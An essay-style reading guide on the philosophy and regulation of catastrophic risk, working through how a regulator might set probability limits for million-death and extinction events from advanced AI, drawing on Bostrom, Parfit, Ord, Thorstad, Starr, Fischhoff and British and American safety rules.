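# Readings in the philosophy of catastrophic risk, and what they say about risk thresholds for advanced AI

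## What a risk threshold is, and which texts help to choose one

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability of a harm of stated severity. If an activity exceeds the limit, its operator has to make it safer, scale it down or stop. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have long used such limits. Since the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024, governments, companies and researchers have discussed whether to set them for advanced AI, meaning highly capable systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The harms at issue include large cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, the loss of human control over AI and, at worst, human extinction.

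Engineers and forecasters estimate how likely such a harm is, but deciding what probability is acceptable depends on whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, how much benefit can make up for a chance of catastrophe, whether very small probabilities deserve their full weight, and whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk. Philosophers and economists have argued about these questions for decades, mostly with dangers other than AI in mind.

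### Risk and expected value

In this field, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it that way. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same definition in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, for which they put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts in autumn 2024.

Expected value combines probability and severity into one number, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that kills 200 people, and otherwise harms nobody. Its expected deaths are 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0 = 2 a year. A mine that is certain to kill 2 workers every year has the same expected deaths. A regulator that limits expected deaths must treat the plant and the mine alike, whereas one that limits the probability of an accident with more than 100 deaths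 may close the plant and will leave the mine open. Philosophers disagree about whether the two deserve the same treatment.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the text to read first, especially sections 4 and 5. "Frontier AI" usually means the most advanced general-purpose models. The paper distinguishes risk thresholds from two kinds of limit that are easier to apply.

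A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms can produce a risky system with less computation, and that many large models have only harmless abilities. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed fairly strongly that nobody should use compute alone to decide that a system is too dangerous (an average of 1.20 on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement).

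A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model triggers safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for an ability, at least roughly, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that capability thresholds were still the usual stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks, because the harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well defended the targets are. Two models with the same score on a pathogen test carry different risks if one developer screens its users and the other lets anyone download the model.

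A risk threshold is stated in terms of the harm itself. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. People care about harm, and a risk threshold states openly what chance of harm is tolerable, while a capability threshold leaves that judgement implicit in the choice of a test score. Expressing risks in a common unit also lets a regulator compare a biological risk with a cyber risk, or the risk from an AI system with the risk from a dam.

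Their argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. Aviation authorities can draw on long records of well-understood failures, whereas advanced AI has little history and may fail in new ways. The surveyed experts shared the worry about poor estimation methods (1.23) and worried even more that companies would play down their risks to stay under a limit (1.44). Two years later, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, or even on which type of model suits which risk. It is therefore not surprising that the experts wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) but were evenly split (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing any system over the limit.

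Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. They say risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part if risk estimates become more reliable. They also argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds.

A made-up case shows how the middle step could work. Suppose the limit on the added yearly probability of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 100,000. Analysts estimate that two groups a year attempt an attack, and that each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success without AI. With help from a model that can correct failed laboratory work, they think the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. The model would then add about 2 in 10,000 to the yearly probability, about twenty times the limit. The ability to correct failed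 laboratory work becomes the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it must show that its safeguards cut the added risk at least twentyfold.

Every figure in that chain is still somebody's judgement, and a bad estimate gives a bad capability threshold. But under this advice, the analysts make their estimates before a finished product is waiting for release, and outsiders can see which estimate affects the threshold most.

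None of this yields a number. Koessler and colleagues describe three usual ways to find one:

- Revealed preferences: look at the level of risk that people seem to accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and infer what they would accept elsewhere.
- Other industries: take over a limit that regulators already apply, for instance to aircraft or reactors.
- Cost-benefit analysis: put expected gains and losses into one unit, usually money, and allow the risk if the gains are larger.

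Schuett and colleagues found only mild support for any method. Asking experts scored 0.63, copying other industries 0.61, cost-benefit analysis 0.59 and revealed preferences −0.02. Although respondents mildly supported copying other industries, they agreed more strongly (0.82) that limits from those industries may not apply to AI. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty.

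### What the number covers

A risk threshold such as 1 in 10,000 is incomplete until a regulator has specified what it covers. The regulator first needs to specify the type of harm, because deaths, injuries and economic losses need separate limits. It also needs to specify the period, because a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 adds up to almost 10% over a century. Territory matters because a national regulator might count only deaths at home, and an event that kills a million people worldwide could kill very few of them there. Causation is harder to specify. If a terrorist uses an AI system for one step out of ten, the regulator needs a rule for whether to attribute the resulting deaths to the system.

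The regulator must also decide whether to limit total risk or added risk. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a limit on added risk is usually better. They insist on measuring it as an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Measuring added risk also requires a baseline. This could be a world with current AI systems or without them, and it could include only competitors' systems or the company's own as well. If it includes systems that competitors are expected to release, each company can justify acting recklessly by saying that the others will.

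Companies use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and rival models, and they warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which the overall risk rises while no single comparison looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns of a slippery slope towards ever more dangerous models. A fixed baseline prevents this gradual increase. If each new model may instead carry 10% more risk than the one before it, the permitted risk grows more than tenfold after 25 models.

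The strictness of a risk threshold depends on which hazards it covers, as the American rules for rocket launches show. Until 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied three limits to a commercial launch, each of 30 in a million: one for falling debris, one for toxic release and one for distant blast effects. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged them into a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for the three hazards combined. The old limits already allowed a total of 90 in a million, so the ceiling rose by about a ninth, although comparing 30 in a million with 100 in a million would suggest that it more than tripled. The change was bigger for some launches. For example, a rocket with a debris risk of 95 in a million and no other hazard would have broken the old rule but satisfies the new one.

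The FAA loosened the rule further by rounding the result to one significant digit, so a launch at 149 in a million still passes. The company ACTA objected that the gap between 100 and 149 was "real and significant". The agency replied that the estimates were too rough to support a second digit, since valid methods put the Delta II's probability of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%, even after 227 launches. Estimates for advanced AI are surely rougher.

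The 1 in 10,000 figure is an expected number of casualties per launch, not a probability. The current rule, in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, keeps this limit for the public but leaves out people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch operations. For an orbital launch, it covers only the flight from liftoff to orbit. A separate limit of 1 in a million per launch applies to the risk to each individual member of the public. Neither limit caps the number of launches in a year. If a regulator borrowed the 1 in 10,000 figure for AI and read it as the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills a million people, it would be accepting 100 expected deaths a year, a million times the expected casualties that the rule permits for one launch.

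### The worked case

A hypothetical regulator licenses AI systems one at a time. For each system it must state two limits, each the highest yearly probability it will accept of a particular event. The million-death limit is for an event that kills 1 million people, and the extinction limit is for an event that kills everyone, about 8 billion people.

Deaths anywhere in the world count. An event counts against a system if it would not have happened in a world without advanced AI and the system made a real contribution to it, whether through misuse or its own behaviour. Both limits therefore apply to the risk a system adds compared with a world without advanced AI, and a developer cannot excuse its system by pointing to a rival's. Because the limits apply to each system separately, the regulator also has to watch how many licences it grants. Twenty systems at the limit together carry up to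 about twenty times the risk of one.

Expected value can be used to set the ratio between the two limits, but not the limits themselves. If deaths are the only loss that counts, and every death counts equally, an event that kills 8 billion people is 8,000 times as bad as one that kills 1 million, so the extinction limit should be 8,000 times as strict. If the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 1 million, the limit for extinction would then be 1 in 8 billion. People who think extinction destroys more than the lives of those who die will want a larger ratio, and people who distrust calculations with probabilities as small as 1 in 8 billion may not accept any fixed ratio.

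### The texts

Most of the writing that bears on the two limits is older than the debate about AI thresholds. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, studied the risks of technology, as did Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who were psychologists and decision analysts. Among the economists, Daniel Ellsberg studied choices with unknown probabilities, Martin Weitzman studied climate catastrophe, and Charles Jones writes about AI. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar, and Derek Parfit, Nick Bostrom, Hayden Wilkinson, Stephen Gardiner and Sven Ove Hansson are philosophers. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote together about estimates of very low risk, with the safety of a particle collider as their main example.

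In the table, texts marked "easy" need no background, those marked "medium" require some patience with abstract argument or simple formulas, and those marked "hard" contain technical philosophy or mathematics.

| Order | Text | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Koessler and colleagues, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) | What is a risk threshold, and what should it be used for? | Easy |
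| 2 | Bostrom, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) | Why might extinction be far worse than the deaths it involves? | Medium |
| 3 | Parfit, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Part Four | Do people who may never exist count, and how? | Hard |
| 4 | Starr, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) | What risks do people already accept, and in return for what? | Easy |
| 5 | Fischhoff and colleagues, *Acceptable Risk* (1981) | How good are the standard methods for deciding what is safe enough? | Medium |
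| 6 | Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) | How much extinction risk could faster economic growth justify? | Medium |
| 7 | Weitzman, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) | Can rare extremes swamp a cost-benefit analysis? | Hard |
| 8 | Bostrom, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) | What goes wrong if tiny chances of vast gains always count in full? | Easy |
| 9 | Wilkinson, *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) | What must one give up to ignore such chances? | Hard |
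| 10 | Ellsberg, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) | Is it reasonable to treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones? | Medium |
| 11 | Gardiner, *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) | When does it make sense to plan for the worst case? | Medium |
| 12 | Sunstein, *Laws of Fear* (2005) | Can a rule of precaution guide choices when every option carries risk? | Easy |
| 13 | Hansson, *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) | When may one person expose another to a risk? | Medium |
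| 14 | Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable* (2010) | How far can one trust an estimate of one in a billion? | Medium |

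## Deciding which losses the threshold must count

The ratio of 8,000 between the regulator's two limits comes from counting deaths. By that measure, killing everyone is exactly as bad as 8,000 separate disasters, spread over many centuries, that each kill a million people and leave humanity to recover. Many philosophers think killing everyone is far worse than all those disasters combined.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) is the text to read first, especially section 1, which contains his classification of risks, arithmetic and decision rule. The argument builds on two pages by Derek Parfit.

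### Parfit's three outcomes

In the concluding chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984, pp. 453–454) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He assumes that each outcome is worse than the one before and asks which of the two gaps is greater. He thinks most people would pick the gap between peace and the 99% war, and a count of deaths supports them. With 8 billion people alive, the first gap is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit nevertheless believes that the second gap is "very much greater".

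His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's possible history were a single day, its history so far would take up a fraction of a second. That history could continue after the 99% war but not after the 100% war.

Parfit expects two very different groups to agree that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it involves. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction prevents. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress, most of which may lie in the future. A regulator can put a number on the lost happiness by estimating how many people would have lived, but nobody has a unit for measuring the lost achievements.

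The comparison depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. Eighty million people is roughly the population of Germany, so recovery is plausible, but if they never recovered, the 99% war would cause most of the loss that the 100% war would. In this argument, extinction is so bad because humanity cannot recover from it, and the same could be true of other disasters.

### Bostrom's grid and his count of future lives

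Bostrom's grid has two axes, scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational (many generations) to pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. Existential catastrophes are both pan-generational and crushing. An event that kills a million people would go in or near the same cell as the genocide. The grid therefore places the regulator's two events far apart, but it doesn't measure the distance between them.

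In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill fairly few people and still qualify. Legal definitions of catastrophe tend to count deaths and damage, so they could exclude such a dictatorship, and it could also fall outside both limits in the worked case. A regulator who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should therefore widen the second limit from extinction to existential catastrophe.

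Bostrom then estimates what is at stake. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, each living about a century:

10^9 years × 10^9 people ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

He considers this estimate conservative. His lower bound is 10^34 years of human life if humanity settles other star systems, and 10^54 if most future minds run on computers. Even with the smallest figure, reducing the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The dispute about fanaticism is over whether anyone should act on expected values that come from multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

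An estimate of 10^16 lives is enough for the worked case. It raises the loss from extinction from 8 billion lives to about 10^16, an increase of about 1.25 million times. Extinction is then about 10 billion times as bad as an event that kills a million people, rather than 8,000 times as bad.

Bostrom derives from these stakes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people with impartial, altruistic aims and accepts that other moral goals exist. It would be a strange licensing rule if taken literally, because the regulator would have to refuse a system that cures most cancers if it added any existential risk. The regulator would also have to license a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction if that system removed a 2 in 1,000 chance of extinction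 from other sources. Maxipok compares options, so it does not set a fixed risk threshold.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to the rule from within the long-term view. They argue that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, people can do a great deal for the long run without changing the chance of existential catastrophe. For a regulator, this means that an AI system could satisfy a limit on extinction or other catastrophes, however strict, and still leave humanity with a much poorer future than it might have had.

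### Reasons that do not depend on future people

*The Precipice* is partly an attempt to make this case without relying on big numbers. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that the argument from 10^30 future people had always struck him as a bit like a trick, like a proof that zero equals one whose faulty step nobody can find. The future is still the reason that moves him most, but he thinks other reasons are sufficient without it, and he goes through them in chapter 2 of the book, *Existential Risk* (pages 35–64).

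The most obvious reason concerns the present. In almost any realistic scenario, everyone alive would die early and see the end of everything they cared about. This reason gives roughly the ratio of 8,000.

Another concerns the past. Ord takes the idea of a partnership between generations from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century political thinker. Without knowledge handed down by earlier people, nobody alive could make even a crude iron shovel. The living cannot give anything back to the dead, so they can meet their obligation only by passing on what they inherited. A generation that let humanity end would be the first of about 10,000 to fail to do so.

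Ord also treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. A typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so he compares humanity to an adolescent who has just become strong. On that scale, planning two election cycles ahead is like planning the next eight hours, and risking humanity's future for short-term gain is as grossly imprudent as gambling the rest of one's life for the sake of an afternoon. His last reason is that extinction would destroy something found nowhere else if there is no other intelligent life in the universe.

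These reasons differ in strength. The cosmic one depends on a fact that nobody knows. The comparison with an adolescent assumes that humanity has interests beyond those of its members, which is roughly what a sceptic about future lives would deny. The duty to the past seems the strongest, because many people already feel bound to hand on a language, a landscape or an institution without calculating how many heirs will enjoy it. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, a critical review of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) rejects Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality but reaches a similar position, basing concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a shared project. Bostrom quotes him as evidence that one need not be a utilitarian to give extinction special weight.

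A million deaths would be terrible, but they would not end the project or break the chain of generations. So each of these reasons supports a ratio above 8,000, but none determines whether it should be 10,000 or 10 billion.

### The person-affecting view

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction this year would deprive 8 billion people of the rest of their lives and have no other victims. The 10^16 people in Bostrom's sum don't count, because someone who never exists loses nothing. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised this objection to Ord and found his case for the long-term future incomplete. Bostrom himself reasoned from the standpoint of existing people in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligent AI.

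The view fits much of ordinary morality. Few couples think they wrong the children they decide not to have, and people who would give a lot to save a stranger's life seldom feel a duty to create a new one. On an impersonal view, by contrast, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, so the absence of good lives can count as a loss.

The main difficulty for person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Large policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so within a few generations they change who is born. McMahan's *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* applies this argument to climate policy. Parfit's example is a Risky Policy on energy that leads to a catastrophe in the distant future. The people it kills had lives worth living and would never have existed under the safer policy, so the choice was worse for no one. Nearly everyone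 still thinks it was wrong. Parfit admitted he had not found the principle that explains why. He also wrote that the problem should, if possible, be concealed from people deciding on nuclear energy, because they would choose better if they falsely believed that their choice could make future victims worse off.

An AI regulator faces the same problem. If a system leaves behind a hazard that kills a million people in 2200, a strict person-affecting view gives the regulator no reason to count those deaths, and very few regulators would accept that.

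But the non-identity problem gives Bostrom's sum only limited support. It shows that the welfare of future people matters, whoever they turn out to be. One can accept this and still deny that it matters whether any future people exist. On this view, the victims in 2200 count in full, but extinction next year counts as a loss of 8 billion lives, without adding the people who would never be born.

Adding up every possible life also has a well-known problem. If more total happiness is always better, then for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and looked for a theory that would avoid it and also solve the non-identity problem. He did not find one, and philosophers have not agreed on one since.

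Intermediate views give possible people some weight, but less than existing people. If a possible life counts for 1% of an existing one, then on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 possible lives, extinction is about 12,500 times as bad as the 8 billion deaths alone. The weight has to fall to about one in a million before the loss of those possible lives adds only about as much as the deaths do. So anyone who wants to stay near the ratio of 8,000 has to give possible people almost no weight, or doubt Bostrom's figure.

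A political objection also applies, even if the impersonal view is true. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, note that many citizens do not regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. They add that the argument "overshoots", because a government that acted on it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on it, and that the lives of existing people already justify far more protection than governments now provide. This seems right as a constraint on public regulators. Regulators could still give the future some extra weight, since most people have some concern, though limited, for later generations.

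### How long humanity would otherwise survive

Even someone who counts every future life in full has to ask how many there would have been without the catastrophe. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity survives the next billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, examines what follows if humanity probably won't survive that long.

Suppose there is a constant yearly risk r that humanity goes extinct. The chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n, and adding these chances over all future years gives the expected number of years left:

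(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r ≈ 1/r

Thorstad takes a pessimist to put the risk at 20% per century, close to Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. That is a yearly risk of about 1 in 450, so the expected future is about 450 years rather than a billion. The chance of lasting the full billion years is practically zero.

Thorstad works in centuries and assumes that each one has the same value, v. If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't change later risks, its value is f × v, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because with the higher risk there is ten times as much probability to remove but only about a tenth as much future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, which is a great deal but far less than 10^16 lives.

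A risk threshold limits the absolute probability that an AI system may add, and a given added probability causes a smaller expected loss when background risk is high. If a system adds a probability p to this year's chance of extinction, and the background risk is r a year, the expected loss is about p/r years of human civilisation. If p is 1 in 1 million, the expected loss is about four hours when the background risk is 1 in 450 a year, and 1,000 years when it is 1 in 1 billion.

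The result is awkward for people who cite both a high risk of extinction and an astronomical future, since the first claim undermines the second. Thorstad tests several ways out:

- Later centuries might be more valuable than this one. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth almost 5 million centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%.
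- An action might reduce risk in every future century. A 10% cut across all of them, starting from 20%, is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries.
- The risk might be high now and fall later, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis.

Only the last of these restores very large stakes, and it needs a short dangerous period followed by great safety. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 3 centuries. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for this weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die even after surviving the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

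Ord does believe the dangerous period will be short. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he argued that it can last only a few centuries, because humanity would not survive a risk of one in six per century for long. But the period could end in extinction as easily as in safety, so this argument gives no reason to expect the risk to fall.

Thorstad finds the arguments that the dangerous period will end weak. People who hope humanity will grow wiser give few details. Settling other planets would protect mainly against natural disasters, a risk Ord puts at only 1 in 10,000 per century. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI could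 end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the risks. This is a large omission for an AI regulator, because the technology under review might raise the risk now and permanently lower it later.

His objection succeeds against anyone who just multiplies a small probability by 10^16 lives. It is less decisive against someone who is unsure about future risk. Suppose humanity has only a 1% chance of reaching a state where the yearly risk is 1 in 1 billion. The expected number of future lives is still at least 10^14, because the safe scenario contains so many. Reducing the stakes to a few centuries of future lives requires near certainty that the risk will never fall very low, and Thorstad's doubts about particular mechanisms do not justify that much confidence. But almost all of the expected loss then comes from a scenario that is 99% likely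 to be false, and not everyone will accept that as a basis for policy.

### The ratio in the worked case

The table keeps Bostrom's assumption of a billion people who each live a century, which makes 10 million new lives a year. It also assumes that humanity recovers fully from an event that kills a million people, so such an event does not reduce the number of future lives.

| Who counts | Yearly background risk of extinction | Future lives lost | Extinction compared with 1 million deaths |
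|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | Any | None counted | 8,000 times as bad |
| Everyone | 1 in 450 | 4.5 billion | 12,500 times |
| Everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 100 billion | 108,000 times |
| Everyone | 1 in 1 million | 10 trillion | About 10 million times |
| Everyone | 1 in 1 billion | 10^16 | About 10 billion times |

The ratios in the first two rows are surprisingly close. A regulator who counts every future life but expects the current danger to continue gets a similar ratio to one who counts only the living, so the two could agree on roughly 10,000 without resolving their differences over population ethics. Those differences matter much only if humanity has a real chance of long-term safety.

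A ratio of 8,000 is a sensible minimum, since every reason considered here either leaves it unchanged or raises it. How much higher it should be depends partly on a moral judgement about possible people and partly on a forecast of background risk. The regulator should publish both, because lowering the forecast from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1 million changes the ratio almost a hundredfold.

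## Comparing AI with risks that society already tolerates

The regulator needs one actual probability to start from, as well as a ratio between its two limits. An obvious source for that probability is the dangers people already live with.

The text to read first is Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (*Science*, 1969, volume 165, pages 1232–1238). The best starting point for limits that a regulator has applied is paragraphs 118–139 of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain.

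### What Starr inferred from behaviour

Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, reasoned that a society works out by trial and error how much risk it will accept for a given benefit, so its accident statistics show the level it has accepted. He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure. He measured benefit as the average participant's spending for activities people choose, such as skiing, and as the contribution to average income for things they cannot easily avoid, such as the power grid.

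His plots of risk against benefit suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He thought people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other dangers.

These findings give a rough limit for imposed risks. HSE puts the average background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year. If people voluntarily accept risks up to about that level, dividing by Starr's factor of 1,000 gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for each person. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the event. Starr's rule would then permit a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths a year. His measure doesn't account for how many people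 die together.

Starr's numbers also depend heavily on which data are fitted and how. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked his data. His finding that acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit came partly from miners' wages, which rise with accident rates, but a miner in a safe pit would still expect to be paid. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as basic pay, the remaining danger money rose in proportion to risk. For voluntary activities as a whole, the best-fitting power was 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it has no benefit. Without that point, the power was about six. Doubling the benefit could therefore justify 2, 3.5, 8 or 64 times the risk, depending on the fit. The fitted voluntary and involuntary curves also cross, so no constant factor of 1,000 separates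 them.

Otway and Cohen agree that choice and personal control matter to people, and they point out that Starr attached proper caveats to his results. They object more broadly that behaviour has many causes. Americans' car use rose about sevenfold as driving became safer, but their disposable incomes rose about fourfold over the same period, so people may simply have been able to afford more cars.

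### What people say when asked

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The respondents then stated how much safer or riskier each would have to be to count as acceptable.

Respondents thought most current risks were too high. This is a serious problem for Starr, because it means people can live with a risk for decades without accepting it. Respondents also saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefits. Risk rose with benefit, as Starr had expected, only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level respondents called acceptable.

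The respondents also rated each risk on nine scales, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, whether science understands it and whether it kills many people at once. The answers fell into two broad groups, which the researchers named dread and unknown risk. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey online with 83 Americans. The ranking of risks had barely changed in almost 40 years, but dread had gained influence. It also depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable.

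An AI system that might kill everyone would score near the worrying end of almost every scale, because it would be new, involuntary, hard to control, poorly understood, catastrophic and certain to be fatal. People would presumably want a stricter limit for it than for an ordinary industrial hazard, but surveys are a poor guide to how much stricter. In the repeat survey, the group that had rated risks wanted cars to be about 8 times safer, nuclear power 2.5 times safer and skiing 12 times safer, but would have accepted somewhat riskier commercial aviation. These figures are averages from a few dozen people who were paid $3 for a task of about 90 minutes.

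*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff and four co-authors, argues that no universal number can define acceptable risk, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. People choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, and accept whatever risk comes with the option they prefer. A patient may rightly accept an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of death if the disease is otherwise fatal, and refuse the same operation once a pill works as well. The most relevant chapter here is on "bootstrapping", the book's name for methods that derive standards from past practice. It warns that such standards carry over whatever ignorance or unfairness shaped that practice.

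If this is right, any fixed limit will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. It may block an AI system that would replace a more dangerous one, or allow a system even though a cheap safeguard would remove its remaining risk. The second mistake is easier to correct, because a regulator can set a limit and require developers to keep looking for better options even after they meet it.

### Limits that regulators already apply

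British safety law does roughly that. HSE sorts risks into three bands:

- **Unacceptable:** the activity has to stop or change whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, tells operators to reduce such a risk "almost irrespective of cost".
- **Tolerable:** people put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
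- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is comparable to ones that people treat as trivial in daily life, and following established good practice is usually enough.

The British "reasonably practicable" duty is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an operator may refuse a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a valve would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years, and saving a life is worth £2 million, so the benefit is £400,000. If the valve cost £500,000, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the British duty would normally still require it.

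The boundaries between the bands depend partly on individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies from the activity. The top of the tolerable band is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public when the risk is imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups. Actual risks are usually far below the upper limits. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite" and that worries about wider social effects often matter more.

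Societal risk, the yearly chance that one event kills many people, needs a different kind of limit. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, plotted how often a reactor accident might happen against how much radioactive iodine it would release, and drew a line above which accidents were too frequent for their size. A release ten times as large had to be about thirty times less likely. Later versions put the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the frequency of accidents killing at least that many on the vertical axis.

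HSE fixes one point on such a graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of oil and chemical installations stood close to homes. Engineers estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even the risk of a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, say that HSE's document clearly defines the boundaries for individual risk but gives only guidance for societal risk.

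HSE is stricter about new exposures than about existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if residents would face a risk of more than 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission for a new development costs little compared with making an existing one safe. An AI system awaiting release is like the unbuilt housing in this respect, although a developer that has spent billions on training would consider refusal expensive.

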